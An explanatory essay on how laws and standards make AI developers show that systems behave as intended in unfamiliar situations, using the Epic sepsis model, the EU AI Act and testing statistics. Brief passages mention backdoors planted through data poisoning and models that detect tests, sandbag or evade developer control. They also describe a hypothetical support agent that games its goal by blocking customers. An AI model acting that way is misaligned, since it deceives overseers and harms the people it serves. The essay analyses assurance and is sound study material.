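# Requiring AI developers to show that their systems behave as intended in unfamiliar situations

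## Why unfamiliar situations are the hard case for AI assurance

AI assurance means giving people good grounds to believe a claim about how an AI system will behave. It combines tests, inspections, development records and reports from use into an argument that someone else can check. Engineers have done this for aircraft and medical devices for decades. Lawmakers now ask AI developers to do it too, and the claim increasingly has to cover situations the system never met in training or testing. These situations are the hard case because a model learns its behaviour from examples, and nobody can tell from those examples what it will do with something unlike them.

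The field's vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim is a true-or-false statement about some property of a system, with limits on how uncertain it may be, for a set period and under stated conditions. "Over the next year, on adult inpatients at this hospital, this system will flag at least 60% of sepsis cases before onset" meets that definition, or nearly does, but "This system is safe" does not. Assurance is also not a guarantee. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, tells developers to look for evidence against their own system and warns that if they find none, they probably haven't looked hard enough.

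Claims about a system's behaviour have to be checked against its intended behaviour, which is what the developer, the law or the user has specified that it should and should not do. These parties can disagree, and often none of them has written much down. *Reliability & Trustworthiness*, from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), says a reliable system should meet well-defined requirements even in new or changing environments, but treats how to write such requirements for complex, open-ended tasks as an open question. Nobody has a full list of requirements for a chatbot that both drafts contracts and discusses rashes. Dstl suggests specifying only what the system should always do and what it should never do.

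### How a situation can be unfamiliar

An unfamiliar situation is one where the conditions of use differ from those in training and testing in a way that may change the system's behaviour. Statisticians use a narrower term, distribution shift, for a difference between the mix of cases a system was trained or tested on and the mix that arises in use.

A self-driving car developed on American interstates would encounter new inputs on British country roads, such as hedges, sheep and lanes one car wide. The right response to some familiar inputs would also change. For example, the car should pass a slow lorry on the right instead of the left. The car's own actions can also create new situations. If every such car always gives way, other drivers learn to cut in front of it.

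Different kinds of unfamiliar situation call for different defences. A monitor can detect strange inputs without access to the right answers. When only the link between inputs and right answers has changed, the inputs look the same as before, and the problem shows up in outcomes, sometimes much later. When the system itself creates the new situation, data collected before release may contain no trace of it.

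A general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and is used in many products, faces more kinds of unfamiliar situations than a self-driving car does. A model tested with office workers may end up talking to children or to people in crisis. Users also bring tasks that nobody tested. The deployer (the company that puts the model to use, which may not be its developer) can connect it to tools such as an email account or a payment system, so its errors can lead to wrong transactions as well as wrong text. The model may also share its environment with other AI agents. Dstl points out that systems that work well alone can produce unexpected results together, and that it's then unclear which of them should change.

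Adversaries deliberately seek out unfamiliar situations. They can cause a wrong output by changing an input too slightly for a person to notice. By tampering with a small part of the training data, they can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in circumstances they chose. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reproduce those circumstances. Every released model also faces a new situation when testing ends. A capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently otherwise, which is one cause of the "evaluation gap" between test results and behaviour in use.

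In an unfamiliar situation, an AI system can lose competence, so that its outputs get worse, often visibly, or it can stay competent but pursue the wrong aim. Suppose a company trains a support agent to settle complaints, and counts a complaint as settled when the customer stops writing. During training, customers stop writing because the agent has solved their problem. Then the company gives the agent permission to block senders. An agent that learned to solve problems will keep solving them, but one that learned to make the messages stop can now do so much faster by blocking customers. The company could not have used the training results to tell which of the two it had.

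More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped either. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) show why formally in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Let *o* stand for everything observed and *z* for a hidden attribute or mechanism. Every statistical model of the form *p(o) q(z|o)* yields the same distribution of observations, *p(o)*, whatever *q* is, so even perfect knowledge of that distribution can't identify the true *q*. Identifying it takes a different kind of evidence, or an assumption that someone is prepared to defend. The paper discusses inferences about people, such as job applicants, but the argument applies equally to inferences about what an AI model has learned to aim at.

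### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues checked the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and got 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. According to the University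 of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a patient who set off an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Distribution shift, here the model's failure in an unfamiliar hospital, explains at most part of the drop. Epic had identified its cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores from patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong; the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts, so they had never agreed on how the model was intended to behave.

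A model that has learned to predict when doctors will suspect sepsis looks good on the patients they suspect but adds little for the ones they miss. Later work supports the view that this model learned to predict doctors' suspicion rather than sepsis itself. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss on data from before patients received tests or treatment.

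There are also signs of real shift. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes weaker results in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. Another change came with COVID-19, which could not have been in the training data. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Patient numbers fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study didn't measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

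Some hospitals have since replaced this model with a second version, which Epic released in 2022 and which each hospital can retune on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports areas under the curve from 0.82 to 0.92 for retuned copies, based on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Epic's own figure was 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figure was about right. The sites still varied widely in the score threshold that caught 60% of cases, which was 14 at one and 37 at another.

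The result also depends on whether one evaluates patients or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran the second version without retuning at three hospitals around Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). It reached 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, but only 0.62 when judged prediction by prediction, which is closer to how clinicians encounter the alerts. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model.

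### Why checking against a specification does not carry over

Conventional software assurance checks a program against a written specification, and aviation does this most strictly. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes the rules for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. The applicant must trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that can't be traced to a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works.

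The trail gives engineers a reason to trust the program on inputs nobody tried. If the code contains a rule for all sensor readings above some limit, an engineer can read the rule and see that it covers them all, so a few tests can stand in for thousands.

A trained model has no such trail. Its requirements are expressed imprecisely through the training data. Labelled pictures of cats, for example, convey only that things roughly like these are cats. The model is a very large set of numbers adjusted by training, and an engineer can't identify which of them implement a given requirement. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, accepts that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe through a flow-down of requirements, and that they may be sensitive to changes in operating context. Failed tests are also less useful because, as Dstl observes, it can be difficult to know how to change the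 algorithm in response.

In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) argues that because generative AI rests on statistical prediction, assurance about its results can only be probabilistic. But a probability of success applies only to the kinds of cases sampled. Even the usual precaution of holding back part of the data for testing gives limited protection. If every X-ray from the sickest ward carries the same scanner mark, a random split puts marked X-rays in both the training and test data, and a model that has learned to spot the mark rather than the illness passes the test. Mukundan and colleagues therefore argue that evidence should justify only the use that was tested. A good score at detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs supports using the system for that task, but doesn't yet support letting it decide who gets treated in a particular clinic.

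The old methods did not work perfectly. A program can pass verification, which checks it against its specification, and still fail validation, which checks it against what the user needs. Shaw retells a forty-year-old example of a computer-controlled chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the computer was required to leave all controlled variables as they were. The engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant valve settings. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated.

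*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further and blames the belief that machine learning is wholly new for a widespread abandonment of requirements engineering, which means working out what a system is for. It argues that formal verification always rested on strong assumptions and never covered how verified parts interact. By contrast, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "specification bottleneck" in which safety requirements for machines with learned components are rarely written as complete formal specifications, so verifiers have too little to verify against. Both seem right. Nobody can specify everything a model should do, but somebody could have written down in 2018 which definition of sepsis the alerts should track. Much of the later dispute might then have surfaced before the hospitals switched the alerts on.

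### Three ways to write the rule

A lawmaker who wants assurance can prescribe a method, a process or a result. For a sepsis model, a method rule might require the developer to test it on patients from five hospitals that supplied no training data. A process rule might require every hospital to check the model on its own patients before use and to name someone authorized to switch it off. A result rule might require at least a quarter of the model's alerts to be correct.

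The method rule is the easiest to enforce, but it is useful only if the regulator knows which method works. In 2021 Dstl judged that AI didn't yet have the recognised good practice that traditional assurance relies on, and in 2026 Shaw complained that software engineers still lacked consistent, comparable descriptions of their assurance techniques. A process rule is less demanding for the regulator and adapts as techniques improve, but a developer can follow every step and still release a model that fails.

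The result rule directly measures what people care about, and it may well be the best of the three for familiar conditions. But the second Epic model's results varied across the health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 26% and 25% of flagged patients actually had sepsis at two of the systems, compared with 20% and 13% at the other two. The same product could therefore pass at two systems and fail at the others. A result measured in one place doesn't establish how a product will perform in another, and there is no result to measure for a situation that nobody has met yet. Rules about unfamiliar situations therefore have to rely on method and process more than a regulator might like.

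Any rule has to apply at some stage of a system's life. The developer tests the system before release. Because tests cover only the conditions someone tried, the developer or the regulator limits use to similar conditions. An update can invalidate both the tests and the limits, so someone must control changes. The world can also change without any update, as it did in the spring of 2020, and only monitoring will detect that. Developers do most of this work themselves and have an incentive to view the results favorably, so outsiders audit it. Finally, someone must justify in writing the conclusion that the evidence shows the system is safe enough to use.

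## What laws and standards ask developers to show

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of many kinds of AI products to make those products perform consistently, but these developers don't have to comply before December 2027. Laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they handle risk. The US Defense Department requires more than the EU or the states do, but only for weapons. All of these rules leave a lot of room to decide what counts as good enough, and the developer usually decides.

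### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act's most detailed rules apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of one. A sepsis model sold to European hospitals would probably qualify this way, as a medical device. A system can also be high-risk because it is used in areas such as hiring, education, credit or law enforcement, so a program that ranks job applicants would qualify. Most duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the "provider". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording.

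Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Before release, it must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it set in advance. For a sepsis model, one threshold might be that the model catches at least 60% of cases, with 95% confidence.

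Setting the threshold first stops a developer from running ten tests and reporting only the one it passed, but the developer can still choose an easy threshold. The metrics and thresholds need only be appropriate to the intended purpose, and Article 9 doesn't specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For most of the listed uses, providers carry out the conformity assessment (the formal check against the Act's requirements) themselves, so the company that wants to sell the product makes the first judgment.

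Article 9 wouldn't have settled the dispute over Epic's sepsis model either, because Epic could have set its threshold using its own definition of sepsis. Article 10 might have helped. As Mukundan and colleagues point out, it covers the assumptions a provider makes about what its data measure and represent. If a provider had been required to write down "we treat this billing code as a sign of sepsis", a regulator could at least have objected to that assumption.

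Article 13 requires providers to state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy and robustness that they tested and that deployers can expect, along with any known and foreseeable circumstances that could change it. A company that knew its sepsis model did worse in hospitals with many cancer patients would have to tell those hospitals. A hospital could then decide not to buy the model, or check it on its own patients. The rule covers only limits the provider knows of or could have foreseen, so a provider that has tested in few places may have little to disclose.

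### What "consistently" requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring that a system behave as intended in unfamiliar situations. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems.

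Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared this wording with the technical literature. They read robustness as protection against accidental causes, such as a hospital's new X-ray machine, and cybersecurity as protection against deliberate attacks. On their reading, "appropriate" robustness means being "as resilient as possible". This requirement has limits, because Article 8 ties every requirement to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9 lets the provider balance one requirement against another. The standard for attacks is slightly lower, since systems need only be "resilient" to them. Nolte and colleagues suggest this is because providers have less control over attackers than over their own errors.

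The Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". Machine-learning researchers often measure consistency by the variance of a score over time, meaning the average squared distance from its mean, and Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance could count as consistent performance. But variance alone doesn't show whether a system fails in unfamiliar situations. A system that is 90% accurate for eleven months and 60% accurate in the twelfth, when something new happens, has a mean accuracy of 87.5%. A system that alternates monthly between about 79% and 96% has the same mean and variance, though only the first system's accuracy fell sharply in a new situation. Low variance also doesn't imply high accuracy, since a system that is always 50% accurate has a variance of zero.

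Measuring robustness poses a similar problem. The usual method is to measure accuracy on ordinary test data and again on altered or shifted data, and to treat a small drop as a sign of robustness. The provider chooses the accuracy metric, and some metrics make a system look better than it is. In the Michigan study of Epic's model, about 7% of hospital stays involved sepsis, so a model that never raised an alert would have been correct for about 93% of them. It would be just as accurate at another hospital with the same share of sepsis cases, so this method would rate it perfectly robust even though it missed every case.

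Article 15 applies to the whole system, while most robustness research concerns the model inside it. A provider can therefore meet part of the duty with measures outside the model, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. Nolte and colleagues think the provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results. This seems sensible as a minimum, but combining separate results can miss failures in how the components work together.

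The Act also has a rule about systems that create their own unfamiliar situations. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs become its future inputs. A system that has stopped learning can also create unfamiliar situations, as with the self-driving cars that always give way. This rule doesn't apply to such systems, though Nolte and colleagues argue that the Act's general duty of accuracy may.

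### Situations nobody foresaw

Article 9 requires a provider to look for risks before release, but only those that are known or reasonably foreseeable when people use the system for its intended purpose. The provider must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Of these risks, Article 9 covers only those that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

The provider sets the intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. The definition also covers sales and promotional material, which makes it harder for a provider to reduce its duties by describing a very narrow purpose. For example, a company can't easily advertise a hiring tool for every industry and then claim in the manual that it intended the tool only for warehouse jobs. Foreseeable misuse includes misuse that may result from interaction with other AI systems, which matters more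 as companies connect AI agents to one another.

When something unforeseen happens, the provider has to evaluate the new risk using data from monitoring the system after release. So the Act deals with unforeseen situations largely after someone has encountered them, when providers can foresee them happening again.

How much this leaves out depends on how specifically one describes the situation. In 2018 nobody could have foreseen COVID-19, but a hospital supplier could have foreseen that an epidemic would one day change the mix of patients. A duty to foresee only particular events would cover hardly any unfamiliar situations, while a duty to foresee broad kinds of events would cover almost all of them and have no obvious limit. The Act's definitions don't settle which reading applies. The broad reading seems more useful for testing, because a developer can test a model on a different mix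 of patients without knowing what will cause the change.

Article 15 isn't limited to foreseeable errors, so it can cover a failure that nobody predicted. But after a failure in a new situation, the words "as possible" let the provider argue in its defence that no available technique would have done better. To rebut that, an authority would need evidence of what other techniques could have achieved, and in 2026 it would often have to produce that evidence itself.

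### Why the deadlines moved

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the first original deadline.

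The lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards and other guidance on how companies should comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The lawmakers argued that keeping the old date risked a significant and unjustified increase in companies' costs.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That description is largely correct for robustness, whether or not the Act overregulates. The wording of Article 15 is the same as on the European Commission's *Article 15* page from before the change, and "appropriate" and "consistently" are no clearer than they were. Still, there is a reasonable case for the delay, because if the duty had applied in August 2026, each provider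 would have had to invent its own measure of consistency, and each national authority would have had to decide whether it agreed.

The Omnibus also clarifies an exemption for systems already on the market. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't significantly change. The exemption applies even if the conditions in which the system is used change. A hiring model first sold in November 2027 could still be on sale to private employers in 2032, in a very different labour market, without its developer ever having had to satisfy Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

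### The missing standards

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that gives companies one way to comply with a law. Once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission, an authority that disagrees then has to prove its case. Providers can comply in other ways, but they have to document them and don't get this presumption.

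The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness. The original deadline was 30 April 2025. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, describes heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods, participation and governance. Some of these disputes were probably unavoidable, because the experts wanted to finish on time and also to agree on technically sound standards.

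In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. Under the procedure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result in the public enquiry can skip the final vote, and the committee leaves the comments it received for the next version. This saves months but means publishing standards with known objections unresolved. Separately, on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, as reported in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

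In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced the first standard written to support the Act. It covers quality management, meaning a company's policies, procedures and division of responsibilities. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists 14 October 2026 as the date the standard takes legal effect. The standard should help a regulator find out who approved a model and on what evidence, but like any process rule, it can't guarantee that the model works. A draft standard on risk management, which would support Article 9, went out for comment in May 2026.

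The accuracy and robustness standards are much further behind. In May 2025 the plan was to cover both in one part of a larger framework on trustworthy AI, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry from the German standards body DIN. That part now covers transparency. On 4 August 2026, a week after the Omnibus took effect, DIN opened new projects for accuracy and robustness, apparently to replace that plan. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July overview from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists no general standard on either subject among the main European projects. The closest is a draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems. International standards on the robustness of neural networks exist, but following them doesn't by itself create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

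The new deadlines may therefore be hard to meet as well. The quality management standard was about to go out for enquiry in late October 2025 and gained legal effect almost a year later. At that speed, a robustness standard would have to go out for enquiry by about mid-December 2026 to be ready for 2 December 2027. This looks unlikely because the project is only four months old, although the later deadline for medical devices and other products allows another eight months.

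Even a finished standard may not specify how accurate or robust a system has to be. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy standard will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in every sector. No single number would suit both a sepsis alert and an exam-grading program, so the standard will more likely describe how developers should choose a metric, set a threshold and record their reasons. Developers would then comply with Article 15 mostly by following that process, although the article is worded as a requirement for a result.

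### General-purpose models in the European Union

The high-risk rules depend on a system's intended purpose. A general-purpose model doesn't have just one, so the Act regulates these models separately. The strictest rules for general-purpose models, in Article 55, apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm from very advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

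Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus didn't postpone them. The Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026.

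Article 55 has no equivalent of Article 15's duty to perform consistently, so a model that gives worse tax advice in Portuguese than in English might not breach Article 55. But a company that turns a general-purpose model into a tool for ranking job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties under Articles 9, 13 and 15. The company may have no access to the model's training data and may know little about how the model will behave in cases the company hasn't tested.

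The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes in detail what an evaluation should look like. Its Safety and Security chapter is for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with Article 55, but it carries no presumption of conformity, so it protects them less than a harmonised standard would.

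The chapter deals with unfamiliar situations more directly than the Act itself. Signatories must combine targeted tests with open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour. Their evaluations need internal validity, meaning the results are sound for the test itself, and external validity, meaning the results are a fair guide to behaviour outside it. Evaluators must try to bring out the model's full abilities, using tools like those that real users or attackers would have. They must also reduce the risk that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test.

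Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report describing how the company intends the model to operate, including the principles it should follow and how it should prioritise conflicting instructions. This gives evaluators something to compare the model's behaviour with, which was lacking in the sepsis case. The company must also explain why it considers the systemic risks acceptable, allowing a safety margin for what its tests may have missed. It must name the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this explanation would no longer hold.

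That last requirement is probably the most useful one in the Code for this problem. A developer might write that its case assumes the model can't run unsupervised for more than a day, or that nobody has connected it to laboratory equipment. Once such an assumption fails, everyone who has the report knows that the old evidence no longer supports the conclusion. But the developer still has to think of the assumption, and it also decides how much risk is acceptable. No one knows how to guarantee external validity for a model that may recognise a test.

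### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do to reduce that risk, and how they review both before release. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user.

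With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a transparency report that gives the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. But SB 53 doesn't require a model to pass a particular test or to work properly in a new setting. Bad medical advice given to one patient at a time wouldn't count as a catastrophe under the law, even if an unfamiliar situation caused it.

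The law requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. This makes a precise promise riskier for a company than a vague one. A developer that commits to testing every model for 200 hours is in breach if it stops at 150, while one that promises "appropriate testing" faces much less risk. But customers, journalists and rival companies can all read the frameworks, so vagueness can also hurt a company. After less than a year, it is hard to tell whether that is enough to discourage it.

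The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law close to California's, so it now relies mainly on disclosure through a framework and transparency reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 relies on the same two instruments.

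There was a case for dropping the ban, because without agreed tests neither developers nor courts could easily tell in advance which risks were unreasonable. But the ban would have applied even to a company that had documented everything properly, and none of the disclosure duties replaces it.

### NIST's framework and the Pentagon's directive

Parts of the US federal government have written more directly about unfamiliar conditions than these three states have. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In MEASURE 2.5 of the framework, NIST asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it, and to document the limits of its "generalizability beyond the conditions under which the technology was developed".

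NIST's accompanying Playbook separates three questions about validity, as Mukundan and colleagues explain. For a hiring model, these are whether its score measures diligence, whether the link it found between education and job performance is more than an accident of the data, and whether that link holds for other employers and other years. The third, external validity, bears most on unfamiliar situations. The Playbook also recommends documenting assumptions, consulting experts in the field and responding when someone uses the system outside the conditions in which it was validated.

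The framework is voluntary, and a developer can satisfy MEASURE 2.5 by writing that it doesn't know how the system will behave elsewhere. Such a statement would still be useful: if Epic had published one for its sepsis model in 2018, hospitals would have had a clear reason to test the model before turning on the alerts. A state law, SB 53, also gives the framework some indirect force by requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their own frameworks.

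The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which is binding within the department, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires testing to show that these weapons function as anticipated in realistic operational environments, against adaptive adversaries who take countermeasures. A weapon must also complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, or else break off or request further input from a human operator.

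The directive thus combines a required result with a fallback for when the weapon can't achieve it. It also assumes that somebody will deliberately create situations the developer didn't expect, which the civilian texts treat mainly as a security matter. But a test range can reproduce only the countermeasures that testers think of, and a real enemy has good reason to look for others. Outsiders usually can't check the results, because much of the evidence is secret. Even in this directive, the crucial words "realistic" and "as anticipated" leave the department to decide what a weapon has to face before it passes.

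### Results and documented processes

The table shows which texts demand a result and which demand only a documented process.

| Text | What the developer must show | Conditions covered | Result or process |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | It has managed risks and tested against thresholds set in advance | Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Mostly process; the remaining risk must be acceptable, but the provider makes the first judgment |
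| AI Act, Article 13 | It has told deployers the expected performance and its limits | Known and foreseeable circumstances | Process |
| AI Act, Article 15 | The system is suitably accurate and robust, and consistently so | The system's whole lifecycle, including errors in its environment | Result, with no number attached |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | It has evaluated the model and reduced systemic risks | Large-scale harms, including behaviour outside the test | Mostly process; the Code adds a level of acceptable risk that the developer defines |
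| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | It has published a framework and transparency reports | For SB 53, catastrophic risks | Process |
| NIST MEASURE 2.5 | The system is valid and reliable, and its limits are on record | Conditions of development, and the limits beyond them | Both, but voluntary |
| Directive 3000.09 | The weapon functions as anticipated | Realistic operations against adaptive adversaries | Result, backed by required testing |

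## What a passed test proves, in numbers

Under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, a provider might set a threshold of one failure in a million uses and then run tests to show that its system meets it. What a pass proves depends on how many tests the provider ran and how closely they resembled real use. The number of tests needed is simple to calculate, but how closely they resemble real use is much harder to establish, and for unfamiliar situations it matters more.

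### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. If the tests are independent and come from the same mix of cases as real use, the chance of passing *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

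After 300 tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. Even that may not be enough for a popular model, because at 100 million requests a day, a rate of one in a million still allows 100 failures daily.

Published safety tests are usually much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 0.1%, or one run in 930.

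The rule also depends on conditions that are easy to break. Thirty prompts, each reworded a hundred times, aren't 3,000 independent tests. A developer that fixes every failure and reruns the same tests will eventually pass them all without learning much about other cases. If the grader misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

### The share that nobody tested

The condition that fails most often in unfamiliar situations is that tests come from the same mix of cases as real use. Suppose a share *q* of real situations is of a kind that nobody tested. The tests provide no evidence about those, so in the worst case the system fails in all of them. In the remaining share, 1 − *q*, the old bound holds. The bound on the overall failure rate becomes:

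*q* + (1 − *q*)(3/*n*)

| Clean tests | Upper bound if the tests match real use | Upper bound if 1% of real use is of an untested kind |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.099% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1.0001% |

The bound in the last column stays above 1% however many tests the developer runs. After three million tests without a failure, a system handling 100 million requests a day could still fail up to about a million times daily, and all but 99 of those failures would come from the untested share.

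This bound is pessimistic because it assumes the system fails in every untested situation, which a good model rarely does. If someone can justify the claim that it fails in at most a share *r* of them, the first term shrinks from *q* to *qr*. But with both at 1%, the bound is still above one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the one-in-a-million threshold. The evidence for *r* also has to come from something other than the test results, such as a fallback that works even when the model doesn't.

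Nobody knows *q* before release either. Afterwards, a company can sample real requests and check whether each belongs to a kind it tested. If 300 in a row do, the rule of three puts *q* below 1%, and three million in a row would put it below one in a million. Someone still has to decide what counts as a kind. A tax question in Portuguese may or may not be the same kind as one in English, depending on how the model works inside.

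This is the main difficulty for any rule based on test scores. Raising the pass mark or requiring ten times as many tests reduces only the 3/*n* term, which is probably already the smaller one for a large developer. Reducing *q* requires new kinds of tests, or limits that keep the system away from kinds of situations that haven't been tested. Such limits include methods, backed by a statistical guarantee, that make the system decline unfamiliar cases. A law that set a numerical risk target would have the same problem, because no number of similar tests could show that a system meets it.

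### Aircraft and cars

Engineers reached the limits of testing long before language models existed, even on the generous assumption that *q* is zero. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

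They also considered a shortcut, which is to fit a line to the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs, then extend it. In one experimental program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over the first six bugs. The trend suggested that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. Language models partly fit this description, since a company can run thousands of copies at once, and testing on three million prompts is feasible. The bottleneck is then judging the answers, because checking a piece of legal advice, for example, can take much longer than generating it.

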